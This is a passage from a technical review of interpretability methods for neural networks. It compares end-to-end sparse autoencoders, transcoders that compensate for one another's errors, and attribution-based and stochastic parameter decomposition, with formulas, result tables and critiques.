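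One reply to the post defends studying activations on different grounds. The same weights may be safe on one kind of input and dangerous on another, so nobody can judge a network's safety without knowing what its inputs mean. That is a good reason to consider the data, but it doesn't help an SAE distinguish structure the network uses from structure it doesn't.

The post suggests using more information about the network. One can train dictionaries to account for what later layers do with the activations, or decompose the weights themselves. Braun and colleagues later decomposed the weights and applied description length to the parts. Training dictionaries on the network's output keeps the SAE but changes what counts as an error.

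## Dictionaries trained on the model's output instead of its activations

The squared error of an ordinary SAE counts every direction in activation space equally, whether or not later layers respond to it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that this can be wasteful. Just before layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, the activations vary most along one direction, mainly because the first token of each text has an enormous value there. At later tokens the value hardly matters. Replacing it with the value from an unrelated text changed the model's predictions less than the same replacement did for any other of the 30 directions of greatest variance. An ordinary SAE still reproduced this direction accurately, and 593 of its latents formed a cluster pointing partly away from it, compared with two latents in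 that cluster for an SAE trained mainly on the model's predictions.

### Three losses

Let $a^{(l)}$ be the activation vector at layer $l$, and $\mathrm{Enc}(a^{(l)})$ the activations of the SAE's latents. The model's probabilities for the next token are $y$, and they become $\hat y$ when the SAE's reconstruction replaces $a^{(l)}$. The KL divergence measures how far $\hat y$ departs from $y$, and it is zero when they agree. Braun and colleagues compare three losses:

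$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a^{(l)} - \mathrm{SAE}(a^{(l)})\rVert^2 + \phi\,\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(a^{(l)})\rVert_1$$

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\,\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(a^{(l)})\rVert_1$$

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = L_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\rVert^2$$

The first loss is the ordinary one, called local because it depends on a single layer. The penalty weighted by $\phi$ is the sum of the latents' activations. Every dictionary direction has length 1, so an SAE can't lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. The second loss, called end-to-end, drops the reconstruction error. The third adds a downstream reconstruction term, which compares the activations at all later layers with and without the SAE. $L$ is the number of layers, and $\beta$ sets the term's weight.

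A training step under the third loss first runs GPT-2 normally on 16 passages of 1,024 tokens and stores its predictions and its activations after layer $l$. It then runs GPT-2 again with the SAE's output in place of the real activations at layer $l$. The loss gradient passes back through the later layers to the SAE, but only the SAE's weights change. The extra work makes training 2 to 3.5 times slower; at layer 6 it took over 11 hours on one GPU instead of just under five.

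### Fewer latents for the same predictions

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small before layers 2, 6 and 10, with 46,080 latents each and a range of sparsity coefficients. A smaller set of experiments on a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories gave similar results. To compare the losses, they picked SAEs that raised the model's cross-entropy by similar amounts. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and GPT-2 Small's is 3.139 on their data. A latent counts as live if it activates at least once in 500,000 tokens.

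| Layer | Loss | Active latents per token | Live latents | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end + downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end + downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
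| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end + downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The local SAEs need about twice as many active latents or more. At layer 10 the SAEs are only loosely matched, and the local SAE has the smallest rise in cross-entropy, but the gap in active latents is too large for this to explain. Larger dictionaries or twice the training data did not noticeably help the local SAEs. The total number of live latents is weaker evidence, because a higher learning rate reduces it for every loss.

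The end-to-end SAEs also do well on description length, the standard used in the previous section. If each activation takes 7 bits and we tolerate a rise of 0.145 in cross-entropy, the formula gives about 1,500 bits per token for the local SAE at layer 6, 770 for the one with the downstream term and 590 for the purely end-to-end one.

The end-to-end and downstream SAEs also seem to split features less. At layer 6, the cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary is 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the downstream SAE. The local SAE has separate latents for "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", whereas the downstream SAE has latents that fire on "by" in a broad range of contexts. The pattern reverses in one region of the dictionaries, mostly devoted to the marker between documents, where the downstream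 SAE has 48 latents and the local SAE has two.

Braun and colleagues also ran an automated interpretability test on about 200 latents per SAE. The local and downstream SAEs scored about the same when matched on the number of active latents. When matched on cross-entropy, the downstream SAEs scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. SAEs trained on random networks can also score well on automated tests of this kind, so the result shows little more than that readability did not suffer.

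### Another route to the same output

Two local SAEs trained with different seeds learned similar latents, and so did two SAEs trained with the downstream term. Two purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different latents, although they performed about equally well. The end-to-end loss, which gave the shortest description at layer 6, therefore fails the seed test most clearly.

Many different activation vectors lead to the same prediction. Suppose later layers make "Paris" more likely when the activation has a component along direction $u$, and also when it has one along $v$, which the network normally uses for something else. If the real activation contains $u$, an SAE that supplies $v$ instead can have the same KL divergence as one that supplies $u$. If the later layers amplify $v$ more strongly, the SAE's latent needs a smaller activation, so the sparsity penalty favours $v$ over $u$.

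Braun and colleagues found signs of such detours. The end-to-end SAE at layer 6 had a much larger reconstruction error than the local one at every later layer, though the two gave about equally good predictions. Part of the difference came from the length of the vectors. At positions after the first token, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions averaged 31% of the original length, compared with 92% for the local SAE's. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so the next layer can still produce the right output from a shortened vector. But that layer then adds an update of normal size to a stream that is too short. An update a tenth as long as the original stream would be about a third as long as the shortened one. Correcting for length reduced the errors considerably, but the end-to-end SAE still matched the later activations less well than the local one.

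The downstream term penalizes such detours, since a wrong direction at layer 6 usually causes wrong activations in later layers. With this term, the errors in later layers were nearly as small as the local SAE's, and many latents resembled the local SAE's. Most of the advantage in active latents remained.

The term also brings back some of the original problem. The residual stream carries information forward even if no layer uses it, so penalising errors in later activations rewards the SAE for preserving irrelevant directions. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage less important features. They set $\beta$ to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 and to 0.05 at layer 10, without exploring other values extensively. The low value at layer 10 may be why the SAE there could ignore the irrelevant direction. A person still has to decide how far the SAE may depart from the real activations,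 because counting bits or latents does not determine this.

### How easily a small correction improves the output

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short fine-tune at the end of ordinary training can give most of the gain from end-to-end training. Karvonen trained SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B with the ordinary loss for 475 million tokens, then for 25 million more with a mixture of KL divergence and reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. This matched or beat using the mixture throughout when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active, but did worse with 20. A rank-two change to the weights of an ordinary SAE achieved more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Other small corrections gave similar gains, but combining them added little, so Karvonen suspects that they all fix the same simple error.

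*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) leaves an existing SAE unchanged and fits small low-rank changes to the language model's weights. In Karvonen's comparison, this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the SAE. Shabalin and Piotrowski's neurons also rely on a correction, a linear one, without which they do worse than transcoders on KL divergence. Adding more terms to that correction improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this to mean that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour, which supports Braun and colleagues' complaint about squared error. But if neurons, an unchanged SAE and a fine-tuned SAE can all come close to the right output after a small correction, a low KL divergence doesn't show which of them has the right units.

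SAEs trained entirely end to end also scored lower on several tests in SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, despite having similar cross-entropy. One of these tests measures whether an intervention can change one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing another, such as its language. Karvonen suggests that the SAEs may have found different features. Another possible cause is that end-to-end training uses whole passages, so each batch contains many related activations. The network's real features might also be more tangled than the features that score well on these benchmarks.

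### Transcoders that correct one another

When every layer has a dictionary, the dictionaries can compensate for one another as well as exploit later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They replaced its four MLPs with transcoders that had 8, 16 or 32 active latents per layer and were trained to minimise the KL divergence of the final output.

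They used three protocols. In the clean-input protocol, each transcoder receives the residual stream that the original model would have computed. In the error-propagating protocol, it receives the stream after the earlier transcoders have altered it. In the single-layer protocol, only one transcoder is in place at a time. A transcoder that accurately copied its MLP should do about equally well under all three.

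| Training protocol | Rise in cross-entropy under the same protocol | Rise under a different protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean input) |
| Single layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four replaced) |

A rise of 0.18 in loss divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.2, while a rise of 2.9 to 3.5 divides it by 18 to 33. Among the transcoders replacing all four layers, those with the best result under their own protocol were therefore close to useless under another. Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents contribute to the outputs of several MLPs, showed the same pattern.

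Bushnaq and colleagues interpret this as the transcoders compensating for each other's errors. Suppose two MLPs each add 5 to a quantity that determines the prediction. Transcoders that add 8 and 2 give the right total, so they have the same loss on the final output as an accurate pair, although neither copies its MLP. The transcoders' errors cancel only under the conditions they were trained in.

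Judging by the other two rows of the table, unfamiliar inputs probably account for only part of the rise of about 3 in cross-entropy. Any learned function may fail on such inputs, so a transcoder could copy its MLP well on clean inputs and still break down once earlier errors have altered them. But the transcoders trained with propagating errors failed on clean inputs, which are the inputs the real MLPs receive. The transcoders trained one layer at a time had also seen only clean inputs, but had no chance to learn to cancel one another's errors, and their cross-entropy rose by less than 1 when all four were in place. Bushnaq and colleagues' own parameter decomposition, which a later section covers, stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all three protocols.

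Training can avoid compensation if the loss tests for it. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders in all 28 layers of a language model with seven billion parameters. Each transcoder learned the difference that training on reasoning had made to one MLP. Since each layer can be either an original or a replacement, there are $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, possible combinations. They sampled the simplest ones during training by running the first layers of one version followed by the remaining layers of the other, and used a "bridging loss" to penalise any change in the output.

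With the bridging loss, replacing some of the layers always changed the output less than replacing all of them, which suggests that later transcoders were not repairing the errors of earlier ones. Without the bridging loss, activation error stayed low, but the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially. This is a reason for caution about the downstream term, because the loss still penalised activation errors at every layer. Small errors can evidently lie in directions that the remaining layers are sensitive to. The success of the bridging loss may not carry over to ordinary transcoders, however, because the transcoders in this experiment modelled only a difference and left most of the computation to the original MLPs.

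Transcoders could match the MLP outputs exactly at every layer and still compute them differently. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, illustrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If one input recurs often in the data, a transcoder can give that input its own latent and still produce the right answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model of Boolean logic with a known solution. It reports that cross-layer transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations, which matches the behaviour but leaves the intermediate steps out of the explanation.

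### What functional importance secures

Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it is important for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution. If an SAE has a low KL divergence, its reconstructions contain enough information for the rest of the network to make nearly the same predictions on text from that distribution. This is a good reason to prefer end-to-end training when the aim is to explain predictions with few latents.

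The standard concerns average behaviour, though, so a dictionary can meet it while damaging a particular ability. Deshpande inserted the decoder-preserving SAEs described in the previous section into GPT-2 and compared them with ordinary SAEs. The decoder-preserving SAEs had 1% to 3% lower KL divergence on natural text, but their accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task that requires the model to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. These SAEs were not trained end to end, but the result shows that average KL divergence can improve while performance on a specific task gets worse. Deshpande also notes that end-to-end losses preserve only the downstream computation that the frozen model carries out, whereas a newly fitted classifier might use information that the model ignores.

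Functional importance also doesn't determine how to divide what matters into parts. If colour and shape in the earlier example lie along perpendicular directions of length 1, six separate latents represent a blue square with two activations of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. Nine combined latents represent it with a single activation of $\sqrt 2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly, so the KL divergence and the downstream errors are zero either way. All three losses are therefore lower for the combined latents, even if every later layer processes colour and shape separately. To find out whether the layers do so, one has to examine the weights that act on these directions.

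## Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector, $\theta^*$, and splits it into parameter components, which are vectors of the same length that add up to $\theta^*$. A component can therefore include parts of many weights across many layers.

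Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that a single vector in the space of weights implements this fact, even though many neurons in several layers may take part in storing it. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and removing the vector should have no effect on all other inputs.

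### Why weights, and which split

A network's weights store what it learns in training, so they are a natural place to look for its mechanisms. Decomposing the weights also allows components that don't match individual neurons, heads or layers. Several components can share the same neurons, and one component can span several layers or act on more than one dimension at once. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions.

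A component may even contain a negative amount of a weight that is positive in the network, as long as other components make up the difference. Filan found this strange in the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. Sharkey, a co-author of the APD paper, replied that we can't presume which directions are fundamental, and that if a network favours its individual neurons, APD should reveal this.

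A vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so Braun and colleagues set three criteria. Faithfulness requires the components to sum to the original weights. Minimality requires that as few components as possible reproduce the network's output on any given input. Simplicity requires each component to use as little machinery as possible, measured by its total rank across the weight matrices. Dropping any of the three allows a useless decomposition. Without simplicity, for example, the whole network could count as a single component. Without minimality, it could be split into single weights, even though nearly every input needs nearly all of them.

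The approach also presupposes what Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity: if a network has a definite set of mechanisms, they combine by addition in the space of weights. In symbols,

$$\theta^*=\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c,\qquad f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_{c=1}^{C}\gamma_c P_c\Big)\approx f(x\,|\,\theta^*)$$

where $f(x\,|\,\theta)$ is the output on input $x$ with weights $\theta$. The factor $\gamma_c$ is 1 for the components that $x$ needs and may take any value from 0 to 1 for the rest. Partial ablation matters because some spurious decompositions survive the removal of all unneeded components together, as a later section explains.

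The components must add up to the network's weights, so if two tasks rely on the same weight, two components can't each contain the whole of it. The weight has to go into a third component, which is active for both tasks.

Braun and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether large networks satisfy the assumption. Mathematical constructions of networks that compute in superposition do satisfy it, up to a little noise. This is somewhat encouraging, but people designed those networks, and training may produce different ones.

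### Counting the bits of a forward pass

APD's idealised loss is the number of bits needed to report which components affected the output on an input $x$, and how strongly. The attribution $A_c(x)$ measures the strength of component $c$'s effect, and each attribution takes $\alpha$ bits to report.

When the components are rank-one, the report lists only the active ones, as with the latents of an SAE. Each active component takes $\log_2 C$ bits to name, where $C$ is the number of components, and $\alpha$ bits for its attribution. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per attribution, that is $10+8=18$ bits.

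Now suppose that two rank-one pieces are always active together. As separate components they take $2\times 18=36$ bits. A single component containing both needs only one index, so it takes $10+2\times 8=26$. Applying the same count to components of any rank gives

$$L_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert A_c(x)\rVert_0\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

where $\lVert A_c(x)\rVert_0$ is 1 if component $c$ is active and 0 if not, and $P_{c,l}$ is the part of the component that lies in weight matrix $l$. Each active component therefore costs $\log_2 C$ bits for its index plus $\alpha$ times its total rank. The value of $\alpha$ also decides when merging two parts pays off, which a later section takes up.

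The formula omits the description length of the components themselves. In the SAE formula, the same omission favored a dictionary that just lists the data, because an SAE can add latents freely. APD's components must sum to the network's existing weights, which limits what extra components can do.

The factor of rank is a more awkward problem. In *All of Alex Semendinger's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments, Semendinger points out that a component's attribution is one number, so sending it should take $\alpha$ bits whatever the component's rank. An author replied that they intend to send a number for each rank-one piece, but conceded that it is unclear what the receiver would use those numbers for.

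The objection matters because, without the factor, every active component adds the same number of bits, and the undivided network has the shortest description, at $\alpha$ bits per input. The preference for simple components prevents this. That preference is sensible, but it comes from the researchers, since the bit count supports it only if one has already decided to report each rank separately.

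### The training step

Neither the rank nor the number of active components has a usable gradient, so APD minimises stand-ins for them:

$$L(x)=\Big\lVert\theta^*-\sum_c P_c\Big\rVert^2+\beta\,D\big(f(x\,|\,\theta^*),\,f(x\,|\,\kappa(x))\big)+\alpha\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The three terms stand for faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. The selector $s_c(x)$ is 1 for components chosen as active on $x$ and 0 for the others, $\kappa(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)P_c$ is the sum of the chosen components, $D$ is a distance between outputs, and the $\lambda$ are singular values. Because $\beta$ absorbs the $\log_2 C$ of the ideal loss, counting bits no longer determines the balance between the terms. Users have to tune $\alpha$ and $\beta$, much as SAE users tune the sparsity coefficient, also written $\lambda$.

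A training step begins with an ordinary run of the original network on $x$. APD then computes the gradient of each of the $d$ outputs with respect to the weights, and from these the attributions:

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x\,|\,\theta^*)\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

The product inside the brackets estimates how much removing $P_c$ would change output $o$. The method uses an estimate because measuring the effect of every combination of removals would take far too many runs. But the gradient gives only the rate of change at the current parameter values, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant as $P_c$ shrinks to zero.

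Attention is the standard case where gradients poorly estimate the effect of removing a component. An attention head uses the softmax function to turn scores into weights that sum to 1. If one position has a score of 10 and the only other position has a score of 0, the first gets a weight of 0.99995. Suppose a single component supplies the whole score of 10. Removing it would cut the weight to 0.5, but the gradient-based estimate is a fall of only 0.0005. APD could then classify the component as inactive when the head relies on it most.

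APD next selects the components with the largest attributions. It uses batch top-$k$, which fixes the average number of active components over a batch of inputs but lets the number vary between inputs. Minimising the ideal loss would determine how many components are active, but in APD the researcher sets the average. If $k$ is too high, APD uses the extra active components to split up a computation that should belong to one. If $k$ is too low, APD can reduce its loss by combining two computations in one component. Braun and colleagues also tried penalising all attributions instead of fixing $k$, but this worked less well, and they don't know why.

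The second run of the network uses only the selected components, and training adjusts them until the output matches the original. This tests only one of the many ablations that parameter linearity requires, the removal of all the other components at once. The selected components could also produce the right output through a different computation, as can happen with end-to-end SAEs, so in some experiments Braun and colleagues trained the hidden activations to match too. They can't require a match everywhere, because in a network that computes in superposition the unused components should add some noise to the hidden values, which later nonlinearities filter out. They describe the right balance as an open problem.

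The simplicity term replaces rank with the Schatten norm, which adds up the singular values of each matrix raised to a power $p$ of at most 1. Rank counts the nonzero singular values regardless of their size, while the Schatten norm falls whenever they shrink. With $p=0.9$, a rank-two matrix with two singular values of 0.5 has a penalty of 1.07, which is lower than the 1.87 for a simpler, rank-one matrix with a singular value of 2.

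*Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* shows that training can exploit this. The post applies APD to a layer that copies its input. With a low weight on minimality, APD split the layer into small, high-rank pieces spread over all the components, which kept the penalty low without making anything simpler. Dividing the penalty by each component's overall size prevented this and produced visibly low-rank components, but the selected ones still reproduced the output poorly.

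Faithfulness loses the least in practice, since the components' sum closely matched the original weights. But in principle, a squared error on the weights counts every weight equally, regardless of how sensitive the output is to it. Braun and colleagues had earlier made the same complaint about how SAEs reconstruct activations.

### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues first tested the method on the toy model of superposition from the first section, which represents five features in two dimensions. They also used a larger version with 40 features and ten dimensions. They took the columns of $W$ as the ground truth, so mechanism $c$ is a copy of $W$ with every column except column $c$ set to zero.

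They defend this choice with their own three criteria, which the columns meet, as the first section showed. So the experiment mainly tests whether the training step, with its stand-ins, reaches the answer that scores best under the ideal loss. This is useful to know, and the columns are a plausible answer on other grounds, but success can't show whether the criteria are the right ones.

Braun and colleagues scored the result by matching each column of $W$ to the component whose corresponding column has the highest cosine similarity to it. The average of these similarities is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). They also compared the lengths of the matched columns.

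| Network | MMCS | Length relative to the true column |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The directions are almost perfect. However, this version of MMCS measures only whether each column appears in some component, not what else that component contains. A single component equal to the whole of $W$ would score 1 on both measures. The plot of the five-feature network's components is better evidence for separation, because it shows that each component has one large column.

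The lengths show that the separation isn't clean. The components sum to $W$, so the 7% to 11% missing from each column must lie in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between features adds noise to the network's output, and that components pick up small amounts of one another's columns to reproduce that noise.

The five-feature network was so brittle that even this result required computing attributions from the sum of the components instead of the original network. This change didn't help elsewhere.

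### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

For the second test, which concerns computation, Braun and colleagues trained a network on 100 inputs between −1 and 1, each non-zero 1% of the time. For each input $x_i$, the network should output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and a single MLP with 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds to it. An obvious solution gives 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this solution, and each function seemed to draw on several neurons, so they concluded that the network computes more functions than it has neurons, which they named compressed computation.

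They decomposed the MLP into 130 components, expecting some to become unused during training. For each of the 100 functions, one component used much the same neurons as the original network. To check that the components were separate, they ablated half of them at random. The output changed little when they spared the components for the inputs that were present, but the error rose sharply when they ablated those components too.

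Some components, however, also handled part of a second function, and ablating those did damage that a clean split would have avoided. This was partly due to the choice of $k$. One input is present on average, but Braun and colleagues set $k$ to 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more inputs than active components. This allowed more active components than the inputs needed, and for many inputs no single component could compute the whole function. Lowering $k$ to 1 reduced that problem but produced more components that covered two functions completely.

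A third network had the same task but divided its 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for the individual functions, and these spanned both layers. This ability to span layers is its clearest advantage over dictionaries that describe one layer at a time. The result was messier than with one layer, with more components covering two functions.

All this assumes that the correct decomposition has one mechanism per function. Sharkey told Filan that the researchers could define the minimal set of components here because they controlled so much of the data distribution. But the data determine what the network should compute, not how, and later work has cast doubt on whether it uses one mechanism per function.

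Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's low error to an accident of its design. The random matrix $W_E$ that places the inputs in the residual stream doesn't keep them perfectly apart, so what the stream carries to the output is a slightly mixed-up copy of $x$. The MLP has to correct this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs, so its real target is

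$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_E^\top W_E.$$

The obvious solution has an average squared error of 0.083 per input. Bhagat and colleagues found that the network beats this figure on sparse inputs only with $M$, and that the advantage grew with the size of $M$, up to a limit. To check whether $M$ merely helps training find a clever solution, they took a network trained with $M$ and continued its training without it. The error went straight back to the level of the obvious solution. The neurons mostly read and write within the 50 dimensions where $M$ matters most. Bhagat and colleagues haven't fully worked out the mechanism, but the network probably isn't computing 100 functions in superposition.

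APD's components still passed the ablation test, so the finding doesn't show that they misdescribe these weights, but it removes the reason for treating them as a known answer. Part of the result was also easier to achieve than it looks. When an input is absent, the weights applied to it in the MLP's first matrix multiply a value near zero, so removing them has almost no effect, even if the weights are random. Splitting that matrix into 100 pieces, one for each input, is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned.

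It is harder to say how the second matrix, which writes the neurons' output back to the stream, should be split. APD divided it into about 100 pieces as well. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), who co-wrote the APD paper, later withdrew this part in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They say they had originally been unsure what the matrix's true mechanisms were. After applying their newer method, they concluded that it is a single component of rank 50, and that APD had split it because $k$ was badly chosen.

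*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) provides a better test. It removes the residual connection, which also removes the mixing. The network still learned only half of the 100 functions when trained on the usual squared error, but it learned all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more.

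Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does this. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's set of the same size, the network's strongest output was always the one for that other input. A description of this code with three adjustable numbers comes within 13% of the trained network's error. They plan to test APD and its successor on this network, where the reference answer comes from analyzing the network rather than from the task.

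Braun and colleagues tested APD on one network whose mechanisms were certain from the start, because they built it by hand. It computes four wave-like functions, each switched on by its own input and computed by its own ten neurons. APD put most of the weights in the right component, but some output weights belonging to two components ended up in others, and some components contained weights that the network doesn't have. This was the best-looking result of many runs. Braun and colleagues suspect that hand-set weights are unusually hard for APD to train on, which may be right. Still, it is worrying that APD did worst on the network whose mechanisms were known independently of its own criteria.

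### Features as whatever activates a mechanism

Interpretability researchers have struggled to define features. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people can interpret count, the definition excludes concepts that people don't have yet. A third proposal is that a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but this defines one network's features by reference to another network. Braun and colleagues propose that a network's features are the properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. "Cat or car" is then a feature only if the network has a mechanism for that combination.

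The idealised loss mostly supports this. Suppose a network has one rank-one mechanism for cats and another for cars. Merging them into one component adds $\alpha$ bits for every picture that shows only one of the two, since the component now has rank two. It saves $\log_2 C$ bits for every picture that shows both. Cats and cars usually appear apart in ordinary pictures, so keeping the mechanisms separate gives the shorter description. If cats and cars nearly always appeared together, merging would give the shorter description, even though the network's weights are the same.

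Filan raised a similar case. A car's steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever the car is running, so APD might return them as one part. Sharkey answered that this depends on which function of the car one wants to explain, and agreed that one has to examine every situation in which one mechanism might be used without the other. On this definition, then, a feature depends on the set of inputs as well as the network. Braun and colleagues would accept that, since they define mechanisms by the training data.

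The definition also moves the difficulty from identifying features to identifying mechanisms. The second matrix of the compressed-computation network responds to 100 properties of the input if it has 100 components, but to none in particular if it is one component that is nearly always active. Braun and colleagues do say components are better thought of as steps in an algorithm than as representations of properties, and the nearly always active component is a good example of such a step.

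They also argue that the definition avoids feature splitting. For example, a layer might apply a $d$-dimensional linear map, such as a rotation, to text. A transcoder can always add latents for ever narrower kinds of input, because its latents don't have to sum to anything. In APD, one component containing the whole map has the lowest loss. If the inputs use all $d$ dimensions, splitting the map adds bits for indexing components without reducing the rank in use. Adding extra components for special cases would mean that the components no longer sum to the network's parameters.

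This is convincing as an argument about the ideal loss, but the algorithm doesn't always follow it. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* found the expected behaviour only with a high weight on minimality. APD then kept selecting the same high-rank components, which one could combine. To test the idea inside a network, Bushnaq and colleagues took the toy model of superposition and inserted a middle layer that copies its input. They report that APD failed to find the right mechanisms there.

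### Cost and tuning

Each component has as many entries as the whole network has weights, so storing $C$ components takes as much memory as storing $C$ copies of the network. Splitting the 67-million-parameter language model from the previous section into 10,000 components would require storing 670 billion numbers. In the worst case, the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights $N$, so memory grows as $N^2$. Computing the attributions also takes a lot of compute, since each output needs a separate backward pass. GPT-2 has 50,257 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary. Braun and colleagues mention random sampling as a way to reduce this to one pass, but they haven't tried it.

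Tuning is just as serious an obstacle. These are the settings for the five networks:

| Network | Features present on average | $k$ | Weight on minimality | Weight on simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 7 |
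| Hand-built, 4 functions | 0.2 | 0.222 | 5 | 5 |

The weight on faithfulness was 1 except for the hand-built network, where it was 0.1. Braun and colleagues say that the results depended on the weights on the losses and, to a lesser extent, on $k$, while the learning rate and the power $p$ made little difference. In most of these networks $k$ is close to the number of features present, which the researchers knew because they had generated the data. Sharkey told Filan that they searched for values of $k$ that returned the known mechanisms. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its mechanisms aren't known in advance.

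Filan suggested that description length should determine such choices, as it can determine the degree of a polynomial. Sharkey replied that one must first fix the permitted error and the size of the singular values, because both are continuous. He expected at most a curve of best trade-offs, not a single best decomposition.

APD was less sensitive to its settings on the larger toy models than on the smallest one, perhaps because features interfere less in the larger models. Braun and colleagues also found that forcing each component to have rank one in every layer almost eliminated the mixing of functions in the two-layer network. Rank-one components also take far less memory, and APD's successor starts from them.

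## Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) in June 2025. Like APD, it seeks components that add up to the network's weights, with only a few needed for each input. SPD's components are small rank-one pieces, whereas APD's were full-size. SPD also trains a function to predict which components an input needs, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts of all the others.

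### Rank-one pieces

SPD splits each weight matrix $W^l$ separately:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^\top$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, which reads its input along the direction $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, so SPD can find five subcomponents in a matrix of rank two.

This saves a lot of memory. In the one-layer network that computes 100 functions, a full-size component has an entry for each of the MLP's 100,000 weights, while a subcomponent needs only 1,050 numbers. With 100 subcomponents per matrix, SPD stores 210,000 numbers, compared with 13 million for 130 full-size components.

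SPD also does not need APD's simplicity penalty, because every piece already has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this penalty conflicted with faithfulness because it fell when components shrank, and other components then had to make up the missing weight.

The drawback is that a mechanism of higher rank, or one that spans several matrices, comes out in pieces that researchers have to group afterwards. In the toy models, they could do this by eye. The sparsity penalty also counts each piece separately, so it favours mechanisms that fit in one matrix, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge.

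### Predicting what an input needs

The causal importance $g_c(x)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much of subcomponent $c$ must stay in place on input $x$. At 0, it should be possible to remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the output. At 1, all of it has to stay. Measuring this directly would take too many runs, so SPD learns to predict it:

$$g_c(x) = \sigma_H\big(\gamma_c(V_c^\top a)\big)$$

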